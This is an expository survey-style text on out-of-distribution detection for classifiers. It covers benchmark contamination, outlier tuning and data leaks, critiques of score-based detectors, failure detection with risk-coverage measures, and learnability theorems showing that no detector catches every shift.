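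Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the architecture, the training method and the ID dataset together. They ranked the detectors by measures that also penalise wrong answers on ID inputs, and used statistical tests to find groups of detectors indistinguishable from the best one. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near-OOD inputs, and detectors based on feature geometry did relatively better as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors were mostly those that measure how badly a low-dimensional subspace reconstructs the features. Correlations between these rankings and the geometry of the trained features ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

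Changing the ID task can reverse the ranking of detectors even within one benchmark. ICONIC-444, a collection of industrial images, includes one task on wheat and one on food-grade products. Krumpl and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for both. On wheat, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.261 and Mahalanobis++ had 0.988. On food-grade products, the energy score did better, with 0.941 against 0.905. PRISM had the best average rank of the 23 detectors (3.04) over 140 combinations of network and OOD dataset, but the energy score also beat it on food-grade products.

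### Known objects in the OOD images

A detector can also score low because of errors in the test set. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet and found that in some, more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet classes (summarised in Balachandran, 2026, *Decodable but Not Detectable*). A detector that accepts such an image is arguably right, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a hand-cleaned replacement.

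If a share $c$ of the images labeled OOD actually show known objects and score like ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of $1 - c/2$ and an FPR95 of $0.95c$. When half of the images are contaminated, the best possible AUROC is 0.75 and the best possible FPR95 is 47.5%.

SSB-hard still has this problem. Krumpl and colleagues found that many of the OOD images that PRISM accepted with the highest confidence were hardly distinguishable from ImageNet classes. The network classified a "cruise liner" as an ocean liner and a "hot air balloon" as a balloon. An image labelled "black olives" showed a whole pizza, which is an ImageNet class. Striped images in Textures resembled zebras. Even NINCO has some doubtful cases, such as a giant clam with a snorkel in the background.

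Contamination probably explains only part of the low scores on SSB-hard. If, for example, 20% of its images were contaminated and detection on those images were at chance, the relative Mahalanobis distance's AUROC of 0.728 on ViT-B/16 would rise to 0.785 on the clean images. That is still well below its 0.872 on NINCO, so the remaining classes would also have to be harder to detect than NINCO's.

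### Tuning on the test outliers

Tuning on the test outliers also makes detectors look better than they are, as in the early tests of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) proposed a test with three datasets to prevent this. The first is used to train the detector, the second provides OOD examples for setting its threshold and other parameters, and the third provides unseen OOD images for testing it.

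"A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors" compared 46 tests that used two datasets with 308 that used three, and found that the usual two-dataset tests could overstate how well detectors work. For example, an ordinary classifier trained to separate the ID data from one set of outliers can score highly by learning the peculiarities of those outliers. The paper also reported that the accuracy of existing detectors quickly approached chance when they were tested on larger, more realistic images instead of small ones.

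Tuned detectors still show this weakness. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector with learned layer weights had the highest average AUROC on OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark of medical images, at 0.984, but only 0.544 on ImageNet-1K. They advise caution with its results because it was the only detector in the comparison that used real OOD examples for calibration.

### OOD classes in the ID data

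Balachandran found a different fault while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a network's attention mechanism and measures how the output changes. The benchmark treated memos as OOD to create a hard near-OOD test, since they resemble the other document types. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The network's training data and the detector's ID data both included memos. The detector was therefore correct to classify memos as ID, but the test counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The audit included 35 such retrained models, 20 for documents and 15 for newsgroup posts.

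The case suggested a way to find such leaks without retraining. The auditor trains a simple linear classifier on labeled examples to separate ID from OOD. If it succeeds almost perfectly while every detector fitted only to ID data stays below an AUROC of 0.65, the OOD class may have leaked into the ID data. Memos fitted this pattern, with 1.000 for the linear classifier and 0.634 for the best detector. For one newsgroup about computer hardware, a difficult but truly new class, the detectors stayed between 0.51 and 0.60, but the linear classifier reached only 0.882.

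Balachandran checked the method on 52 settings with known answers, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It identified 18 of the 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm among 32 clean controls. Twenty of those controls left the same class out of the data used to fit the detector, and none triggered an alarm. The 52 settings share only four trained networks, so they are not independent, and the method needs testing on other kinds of data.

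The method flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair and not to a leak. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the low near-OOD scores on benchmarks such as OpenOOD, which take their OOD images from separate datasets. The risk of a leak is greater when researchers split the classes of a single dataset.

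Even after the leak was corrected, no detector fitted only to ID data matched the linear classifier, which had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 clean settings with seven datasets. The measurements contained enough information to separate ID from OOD data, but fitting the detectors without OOD examples gave no indication of which differences mattered.

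## Whether classifier-based detectors measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute such gaps to what detectors measure, and doubt that better scores or test sets can close them. A detector should estimate the probability that an input $x$ came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability increases with the ratio

$$
\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}
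$$

A feature-based score measures how far the features of $x$ lie from those of the training data, and an output-based score measures how unsure the network is about which known label fits. Neither measures whether $x$ is OOD, because an OOD input can have ordinary features and a label predicted with high confidence, and an ID input can have unusual features or an uncertain label.

This mismatch follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. But one quantity can still be a useful sign of another, as fever is of infection, and only experiments can show how often the scores are misleading. An extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, contains most of the group's experiments.

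### Overlapping features

In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. Its features for pictures of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, a clear case of feature collapse. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Output-based scores can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

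A network can separate two or three classes without learning varied features, so the researchers also tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The OOD data were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet-21K whose classes do not overlap with those of ImageNet-1K. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out examples. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would have no OOD examples to train on. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet. The researchers call one minus its AUROC an irreducible error, meaning that no feature-based detector can avoid it.

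That conclusion is too strong, because the oracle is linear. Suppose a network has a single feature that is close to 0 for every ID image, −3 for half the OOD images and 3 for the other half. A linear classifier can only rank the images by increasing or decreasing feature value, so its AUROC is about 0.5, even though distance from 0 separates them perfectly. Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and energy scores are all nonlinear functions of the features, so the oracle's AUROC is not an upper bound on theirs.

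The highest AUROC a detector can achieve on a given set of features is that of the likelihood ratio between their OOD and ID distributions. A linear classifier reaches this limit only in special cases, such as two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix. The limit applies only to detectors that use the same layer, because earlier layers can retain information that later ones have lost. In a comparison of twelve networks, the linear oracle consistently beat the best of six standard detectors, so its AUROC is a useful reference point even though it is not a proven upper bound.

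### Directions that depend on the outliers

Even when ID and OOD features differ, a detector must give the most weight to the right differences. Li and colleagues tested this by running a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

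The chosen directions did not transfer between OOD sets. For one of the transformers, the 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD made ImageNet-OOD easier to detect but Textures and iNaturalist much harder. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which choose their directions from ID data alone, gave the transformers little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

However, the experiment combines several changes. The analysis uses OOD images, the researchers tuned the number of components on the OOD task itself, and the filter discards directions in which the features vary little. The last change does not require OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a similar filter to ID training features alone, and on convolutional networks it improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 comparisons and worsened it in 14. Some of the 10-point gain may therefore be possible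 without OOD examples, although the filtered detector was still not in the leading group in their rankings.

Another experiment in the extended version gives better support for the claim that the right weighting depends on the outliers. The researchers gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which removes the extra weight that the Mahalanobis distance gives to low-variance directions. As they did so, the Gaussian model fitted the ID data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. In the single-domain experiments described earlier, by contrast, those low-variance directions held much of the useful signal. Researchers cannot tell from ID data alone which situation a detector will face.

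### Uncertain labels and confident mistakes

Networks are less sure about ID images that fit several labels, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Output-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Networks can also be confident about OOD images. On the "striped" class of Textures, all the output-based scores performed close to chance. However, Krumpl and colleagues noted that striped textures can resemble zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so this example is less clear.

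Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the softmax baseline had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other output-based scores also averaged over 60%. But the results varied widely. The maximum logit accepted 84.6% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 network. Evidently, a better network can make a score work much better even if the score measures the wrong quantity.

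The researchers found similar failures in text. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which was 96.3% accurate on ID data. When the threshold accepted 95% of ID sentence pairs, it also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, so detection was no better than chance. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. If the model judges these pairs correctly, a user may want the detector to accept them.

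### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues argue that common remedies, such as combining feature-based and output-based scores, do not fix the mismatch. Their sum of normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either. In principle, no combination can undo feature collapse, but how often collapse happens has to be measured, and it differs between networks and datasets.

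Their objection to outlier exposure is partly conceptual. They say that the network still has only ID classes to choose from, so it remains the wrong kind of model. But the loss itself shows that it can learn the desired ratio for the example outliers. Let $r(x)$ be the density of the outliers at $x$, divided by the density of the ID data and multiplied by the weight $\lambda$ of the added term. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the probability of class $k$ that minimises the loss is

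$$
p_k(x) = \frac{P(k \mid x) + r(x)/K}{1 + r(x)}
$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of the class among ID inputs and $K$ is the number of classes. For an unmistakable cat, a cat-and-dog network should give "cat" a probability of 1 if $r = 0$, but only 0.55 if $r = 9$. Confidence therefore does fall as the ratio rises, although it also falls when the label is uncertain. The stronger objection is that the ratio concerns the example outliers, which may differ from the inputs that arrive later. The loss of accuracy under covariate shift, reported earlier, is an empirical finding about one network and one set of outliers.

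A more direct repair is to add an "unseen" class and train the network to assign outliers to it. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble the example outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Training with only two kinds of outlier makes this a severe test, and more varied examples might well generalise better. Li and colleagues regard the extra class as the most natural repair if the examples represent future OOD inputs, but they think this is unrealistic in many applications, such as autonomous driving.

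They argue against ensembles and other Bayesian methods on the grounds that, with unlimited ID data, uncertainty about the network's weights disappears even though OOD inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a linear layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the uncertainty about its weights with a Gaussian distribution. As they added training data, the uncertainty shrank and detection performance fell towards that of a single network.

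This is convincing for a linear layer, because enough data normally determine its weights. But a deep network may have many weight settings that agree on every ID input and disagree elsewhere, so even unlimited ID data need not remove the disagreement on OOD inputs. The experiment did not include an ensemble of separately trained networks. The conceptual part of the objection holds for any ensemble, because its members disagree about an input's label, not its origin.

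Larger networks and broader pretraining improved detection, but even for the largest DINOv2 network, the linear oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and a large part of the gap between the best detector and the oracle remained. In a separate comparison of 54 networks, the softmax baseline's AUROC generally rose with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well, but the ImageNet-OOD images also come from that collection. These results come from existing networks and do not show that scaling must stop helping.

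### Origin or correctness

One reply to Li and colleagues is that the detectors work well on many shifts despite the mismatch. After removing the leak from the document benchmark, Balachandran tested four classes that were absent from training. Three detectors fitted only to ID data had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.94, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Another reply is that users often care more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they would rather have a model work on images from another hospital than merely flag them. They also point out that designers try to make a classifier's outputs insensitive to harmless changes in appearance, which conflicts with using the same outputs to detect those changes.

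Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose making wrong answers the target. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and a perfect monitor rejects everything outside it. The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers for 1,000 inputs to a cat-and-dog classifier, where the developer counts both pencil sketches and horses as OOD:

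| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 850 photographs of cats and dogs | 50 photographs, such as a blurred cat labelled "dog" |
| OOD | 30 sketches | 10 sketches and 60 horses |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 100 inputs in the bottom row. It catches 70 of the 120 wrong answers (58%) but also rejects 30 right ones. A perfect failure detector flags the 120 inputs in the right-hand column and accepts the 30 sketches. If only new classes counted as OOD, the OOD detector would no longer reject any right answers, but it would still miss the 50 wrong answers on photographs.

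Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 tests, which combined two types of network with 27 OOD datasets. The datasets contained new classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial attacks. Even when the OOD inputs came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. On the altered and attacked images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The share of errors it misses depends on the mix of inputs. If OOD inputs are rare, most errors occur on ID inputs, so a perfect OOD detector catches few of the errors.

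The choice of target also changed how six real detectors compared. Fitting one detector without the training images that the network had misclassified raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

It is also easier to define whether a prediction is correct than whether an input is OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the images become OOD, but for most of them one can still tell whether the network's label is right.

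*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors by the errors users would receive. Its measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a detector ranks four inputs from highest to lowest score, and the classifier gets only the third wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three or four inputs gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.15. A lower AURC is better, and a more accurate classifier also lowers it.

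The table gives their results for a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as ID data. In the three tests with new classes, they left out the ID images that the classifier misclassified.

| Test inputs | AURC, softmax baseline | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New subclasses of known broad classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
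| New classes: TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes: house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The Mahalanobis detector was better on only two of the sets with new classes. No method in the study beat the softmax baseline across the range of tests. Scores designed for OOD detection were best mainly on far-OOD classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar pattern with 22 scores. Simple probability-based scores were best at detecting wrong answers on ID images, but other kinds usually did better on OOD images.

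Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.859 to 0.949.

Failure detection suits a user who wants correct labels, but a hospital may also want to know that a new scanner has changed its images even while the classifier still labels them correctly. A developer can combine the two aims, and there is an optimal rule for rejecting both errors and outliers. Researchers evaluating failure detection must still choose test shifts, because a detector's measured performance depends on which inputs cause the failures.

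Detecting failures instead of OOD inputs also does not solve feature collapse. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks has to give a dog one of those three labels, so its answer is always wrong. A failure detector therefore faces the same overlap between dog and cat features as an OOD detector.

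## Proofs that no detector catches every shift

Every detector misses some shifts, however well it is trained. At a fixed threshold, a detector accepts some region of the input space, which must contain most ID inputs to keep false alarms rare. The detector will miss any shifted distribution that lies entirely inside this region. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the detector accepts everything from 0 to 0.95. If all new inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, their distribution has changed, but the detector flags none of them.

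No choice of threshold solves this. Any detector whose scores vary continuously does worse than guessing when the OOD distribution consists of the higher-scoring half of the ID inputs. A random ID input comes from the lower half with probability 0.5, in which case it always scores below a random OOD input. If it comes from the upper half, it scores above the OOD input half of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.25.

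### Shifts that leave the scores unchanged

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about detectors that judge one input at a time. For any score $s(x)$, even one that uses exact knowledge of the ID distribution $P$, there are distributions $Q$, different from $P$, on which the detector does no better than chance. This failure therefore does not depend on errors in a learned model. The theorem assumes only that there is a set of score values, with positive probability under $P$, at which more than one input remains possible. This is a mild assumption for a detector that reduces thousands of pixel values to one number.

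The proof constructs $Q$ from $P$:

1. Think of drawing an ID input in two stages, first its score and then one of the inputs with that score. This gives $p(x) = p(s)\,p(x \mid s)$.
2. Keep the distribution of scores, $p(s)$, as it is.
3. Where several inputs share a score, make some of them less likely and the others more likely.
4. The new distribution $Q$ differs from $P$, but its scores have exactly the same distribution. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of OOD inputs as of ID inputs, and the AUROC is 0.5.

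For example, suppose the ID data consist of four equally common photographs with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. An OOD source that produces only the first and third photographs, equally often, has the same distribution of scores. A detector that uses only the scores could not distinguish the OOD source from the ID data, even with a large batch of inputs.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a two-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Its log-density depends only on the distance from the centre. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs empties half of the plane but keeps every point at the same distance from the centre. One can even move every point onto a single diagonal line without changing that distance. Both changes leave each point's log-density the same, so neither the log-density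 nor the typicality test computed from it can detect them.

The best score for a particular $Q$ is the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, which requires knowing $Q$. When ID and OOD inputs overlap, an inaccurate model of $P$ can therefore beat an exact one. To show this, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true ID distribution and trained a smaller Glow briefly on 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity faces as the OOD data, the exact density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the smaller model had 0.98. They conclude that comparing detectors is useful only if researchers first specify which OOD distributions matter.

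The $Q$ in the proof produces only inputs that $P$ could also produce, but in different proportions. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier might start to receive more tabby cats than before, and few users would want the detector to flag them. The theorem also does not rule out a detector that catches every input outside the support of $P$, such as one that assigns a score of 1 inside the support and 0 outside. But a developer has only a finite sample from $P$, which leaves the question of what a detector can learn from it.

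### A definition of learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues studied this question for detectors judged by their expected loss in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended the analysis to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Their framework adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of supervised learning.

The training data are $n$ labelled examples, drawn independently from the ID distribution. There are no OOD examples. Later inputs come from a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ is OOD, and nobody knows $\alpha$ in advance. The system must give each input one of the $K$ known labels or flag it. A rule $h$ for doing so has two kinds of risk. The ID risk $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ is its expected loss on ID inputs, and the OOD risk $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ is its expected loss on OOD inputs. If every mistake has a loss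 of 1, the ID risk is the share of ID inputs that the rule flags or mislabels, and the OOD risk is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The mixed risk is

$$
R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)
$$

Two sets define a detection problem. The domain space contains the pairs of ID and OOD distributions that the detector may have to face. The hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ contains the rules from which the learning algorithm may choose, such as all those that a network of a given size can represent. Detection is learnable under risk if there is an algorithm $A$, and a bound $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, such that

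$$
\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_\alpha(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_\alpha(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)
$$

for every pair in the domain space and every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1. Here $S$ is the training sample, $A(S)$ is the rule that the algorithm picks, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest risk that rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach or approach.

This definition requires the same bound to hold for all pairs and all shares at once, but the algorithm only has to match the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$, which may be poor. For example, if $\mathcal{H}$ contains only one rule, which accepts everything, detection is trivially learnable because there is nothing to choose.

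For AUROC, the algorithm picks a scoring function from a given set. Detection is learnable if the expected gap between that function's AUROC and the best AUROC in the set shrinks to zero, again with one bound for all pairs.

### The linear condition

The central tool is a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy. For each pair in the domain space and each $\alpha$,

$$
\inf_{h} R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R_{\text{out}}(h)
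$$

In words, the least mixed risk must equal the weighted sum of the least ID risk and the least OOD risk. This holds only if a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the least ID risk and the least OOD risk.

The condition is necessary because the algorithm is trained only on ID data, so its choice of rule cannot depend on $\alpha$, and the graph of its expected risk against $\alpha$ is a straight line. The least possible risk may come from different rules at different values of $\alpha$. Its graph is then bent, and no straight line can match it everywhere. Fang and colleagues plotted both curves for the energy score, using training sets of 15,000 to 25,000 examples. The graph of the least risk was straight when there was a gap between the ID and OOD data, and bent when they overlapped.

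Suppose there is one known class, every mistake has a loss of 1, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains all possible rules. ID inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and OOD inputs are uniform on $[0.5, 1.5]$. A sensible rule accepts everything below 0.5 and flags everything above 1. The difficulty is the overlap from 0.5 to 1, which contains half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs.

| Treatment of the overlap | Mixed risk, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Mixed risk, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Mixed risk, $\alpha = 0.9$ |
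|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all of it | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Flag all of it | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Accept half, flag half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Least mixed risk | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Weighted sum of the least separate risks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is always 0 because a detector that accepts every input has no ID risk and one that flags every input has no OOD risk. But when ID and OOD data are mixed in equal shares, the lowest achievable risk is 0.25, so the linear condition fails.

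The rule that minimizes risk when 10% of inputs are OOD ($\alpha = 0.1$) has nine times the minimum risk when 90% are OOD ($\alpha = 0.9$). A compromise rule that accepts a fraction $q$ of the overlap exceeds the minimum risk by $0.4(1-q)$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ and by $0.4q$ at $\alpha = 0.9$. These excesses add up to 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. More training data cannot change this, because ID data contain no information about $\alpha$.

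Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper states that, for a single pair of distributions, the linear condition is both necessary and sufficient. An algorithm for a single pair can be designed with full knowledge of both distributions, yet it still fails if the condition does not hold. The obstacle in the example is therefore the unknown share of OOD inputs, not ignorance of what they look like. Knowing a little about the share can remove this obstacle. If the developer knows that OOD inputs are in the minority, accepting the whole overlap is the best rule at every remaining value of $\alpha$.

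### Theorem 4: all distributions

The largest domain space in Theorem 4 contains every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. Detection in this space is not learnable under risk for any hypothesis space in which one rule flags some input that another does not.

The proof takes an input that one rule accepts and another flags. Suppose the ID and OOD distributions both always produce this input, and its ID label is the one the accepting rule gives it. The accepting rule then has no ID risk, and the flagging rule has no OOD risk. But every rule must either accept or flag the input, so its mixed risk is positive for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the linear condition fails.

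Such a pair is not a realistic test, since no one could tell two identical distributions apart. A lemma used to prove the theorem covers more natural cases. It applies when the two distributions overlap with positive probability, some rules in $\mathcal{H}$ bring the ID risk arbitrarily close to zero, and some rules, possibly different ones, do the same for the OOD risk. It does not apply if the known classes themselves overlap, so that no rule can label all ID inputs correctly. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection may be learnable in some of these cases even when ID and OOD inputs overlap.

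They also suggest that overlap may make some near-OOD problems unlearnable, but they regard the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. Two sources overlap when the same picture could come from either, as with the supposedly unknown "hot air balloon" images that show a known ImageNet class. Resemblance alone is not enough, because a photograph of a fox may look much like one of a dog but could not be a photograph of a dog.

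### Theorem 5: no overlap

Removing all overlap does not make detection learnable in general. Theorem 5 covers the domain space of all pairs with disjoint supports, so a perfect rule always exists in principle. The theorem limits the hypothesis space by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is, given here by the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every pattern of accepting and flagging.

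Rules that accept one interval of the number line and flag the rest have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four patterns of accepting and flagging on two points, since an interval can cover both points, either one or neither. They cannot produce every pattern on three points, because no interval covers the outer two without the middle one. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a classifier can be learned. Networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions have a finite VC dimension.

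The theorem has three assumptions:

- For every input, at least one rule in $\mathcal{H}$ flags it.
- The VC dimension of the accept-or-flag patterns is finite.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept.

Under these assumptions, detection is not learnable under risk. The interval rules satisfy all three assumptions and show how learning fails. Let half of the ID inputs be at 0 and half at 1, and let all OOD inputs be at 0.5. An interval from 0 to 1 has no ID risk, and a short interval around 0 has no OOD risk. But any interval that accepts both ID points also accepts the OOD point. When ID and OOD inputs are equally common, the lowest possible mixed risk is therefore 0.25, whereas it would be 0 if one interval could avoid both kinds of error.

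The general proof finds a similar pattern for any hypothesis space with a finite VC dimension $v$. It starts with $v+2$ inputs that a single rule accepts. The rules cannot produce every pattern on that many inputs; intervals, for instance, can produce only 11 of the 16 patterns on four points. The proof picks a pattern that the rules cannot produce, with at least one accepted and one flagged input, makes the accepted inputs ID and the flagged ones OOD, and shows that this contradicts learnability. The first assumption is needed when the rules can flag each OOD input individually but not all of them together.

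There are finitely many digital images, so the third assumption does not strictly hold for them. But the proof only needs one rule that accepts at least $v+2$ inputs. This is easy to satisfy because the number of possible images, even at small sizes, far exceeds the VC dimension of any practical network.

A larger hypothesis space can contain the missing rules, but the algorithm may not be able to find them from its training examples. Suppose there are two million possible inputs. The ID distribution is uniform on one million of them, chosen at random, and the OOD distribution is uniform on the others. After 1,000 training examples, the algorithm has seen at most 0.1% of the ID inputs, and it has no way to tell the unseen ones from the OOD inputs. If half of the test inputs are ID and half are OOD, any rule it picks will be wrong about half of the time, although a perfect rule exists. More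 training examples would eventually help in this case, but if the set of possible inputs is infinite, then for any sample size there is a larger version of this problem in which the sample is too small.

Detection is easier on real images, because a new photograph of a cat usually resembles earlier ones. The domain space in Theorem 5 includes pairs without this regularity. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some more restricted domain spaces.

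### Theorems 6 and 7: the same limits under AUROC

AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs, so the argument about $\alpha$ no longer applies. In the example with the overlapping intervals, scoring inputs by $-x$ gives the best possible AUROC, 0.875, at every share. The difficulty now comes from using the same scoring function for more than one OOD distribution.

Theorem 3 gives the corresponding linear condition. Take an ID distribution $I$ that the domain space pairs with two OOD distributions, $O_1$ and $O_2$. If detection is learnable under AUROC, then for every weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

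$$
\sup_r \text{AUROC}\big(r; I, wO_1 + (1-w)O_2\big) = w \sup_r \text{AUROC}(r; I, O_1) + (1-w)\sup_r \text{AUROC}(r; I, O_2)
$$

where the supremum (sup) is the highest value that the available scoring functions $r$ can reach or approach. The reason is similar to before. The algorithm sees the same ID data whichever OOD distribution comes later, and the AUROC of its chosen function against a mixture is the weighted average of its AUROCs against the parts. Unlike the condition under risk, this one is known only to be necessary.

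Theorem 6 again allows all pairs of distributions. It assumes that two of the available scoring functions rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Detection is then not learnable under AUROC. For the proof, suppose the ID data consist of one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, equally common. One OOD source produces only the cat photograph, and another produces only the dog photograph. A function that scores the dog higher has an AUROC of 0.75 against the first source but 0.25 against the second, and the opposite ranking reverses these figures. Equal scores give 0.5 against both. The best possible AUROC against each source is 0.75, so every scoring function is at least 0.25 below the best against one of them.

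Theorem 7 removes the overlap. It assumes that for every input, some available function gives that input the strictly lowest score of all. It also assumes that the comparisons "$r(x)$ is greater than $r(x')$" have a finite VC dimension $d$, and that the number of possible inputs is at least

$$
(28d+14)\log(14d+7)
$$

Under these assumptions, detection is not learnable under AUROC, even when the ID and OOD distributions always have disjoint supports. The bound is 128 inputs for $d = 1$ and about 650 billion for $d$ equal to one billion. Even the larger bound is negligible compared with the number of possible small images.

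The proof counts the ways to divide $m$ inputs into an ID group and an OOD group. There are $2^m - 2$ such divisions, but the number that the scoring functions can separate perfectly grows only like a power of $m$. So for large enough $m$, there is a division that no scoring function separates perfectly. By the first assumption, for each OOD input in that division, some scoring function ranks it below all the ID inputs, for an AUROC of 1. The linear condition would then require an AUROC of 1 against all the OOD inputs together, which is impossible for this division.

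For example, suppose each available function scores an input by its distance from a point $c$, with higher scores indicating ID, and all ID inputs are at 2. Setting $c = 1$ separates them perfectly from OOD inputs at 1, and setting $c = 3$ separates them perfectly from OOD inputs at 3. No value of $c$ does both, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. A function that peaks at 2 would separate ID inputs from both OOD groups, but none of the available functions does.

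### From the theorems to a particular detector

Each of these results shows that, for any given score or learning algorithm, at least one OOD distribution causes it to fail. They don't show that such distributions are common, or that a given shift is one of them. A detector can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.99 against images of house numbers without contradicting the theorems, and the theorems don't imply that its AUROC will be low on any particular other dataset.

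A problem can also be unlearnable even when a detector can achieve a very small risk. Suppose the ID inputs are again uniform on $[0, 1]$ but the OOD inputs are uniform on $[0.99, 1.99]$, so only 1% of each distribution overlaps. The linear condition fails, and detection is not learnable under risk. But a rule that accepts half of the overlap has a mixed risk of only 0.005, whatever the share of OOD inputs. Whether an overlap matters in practice depends on its size, which the theorems do not specify.

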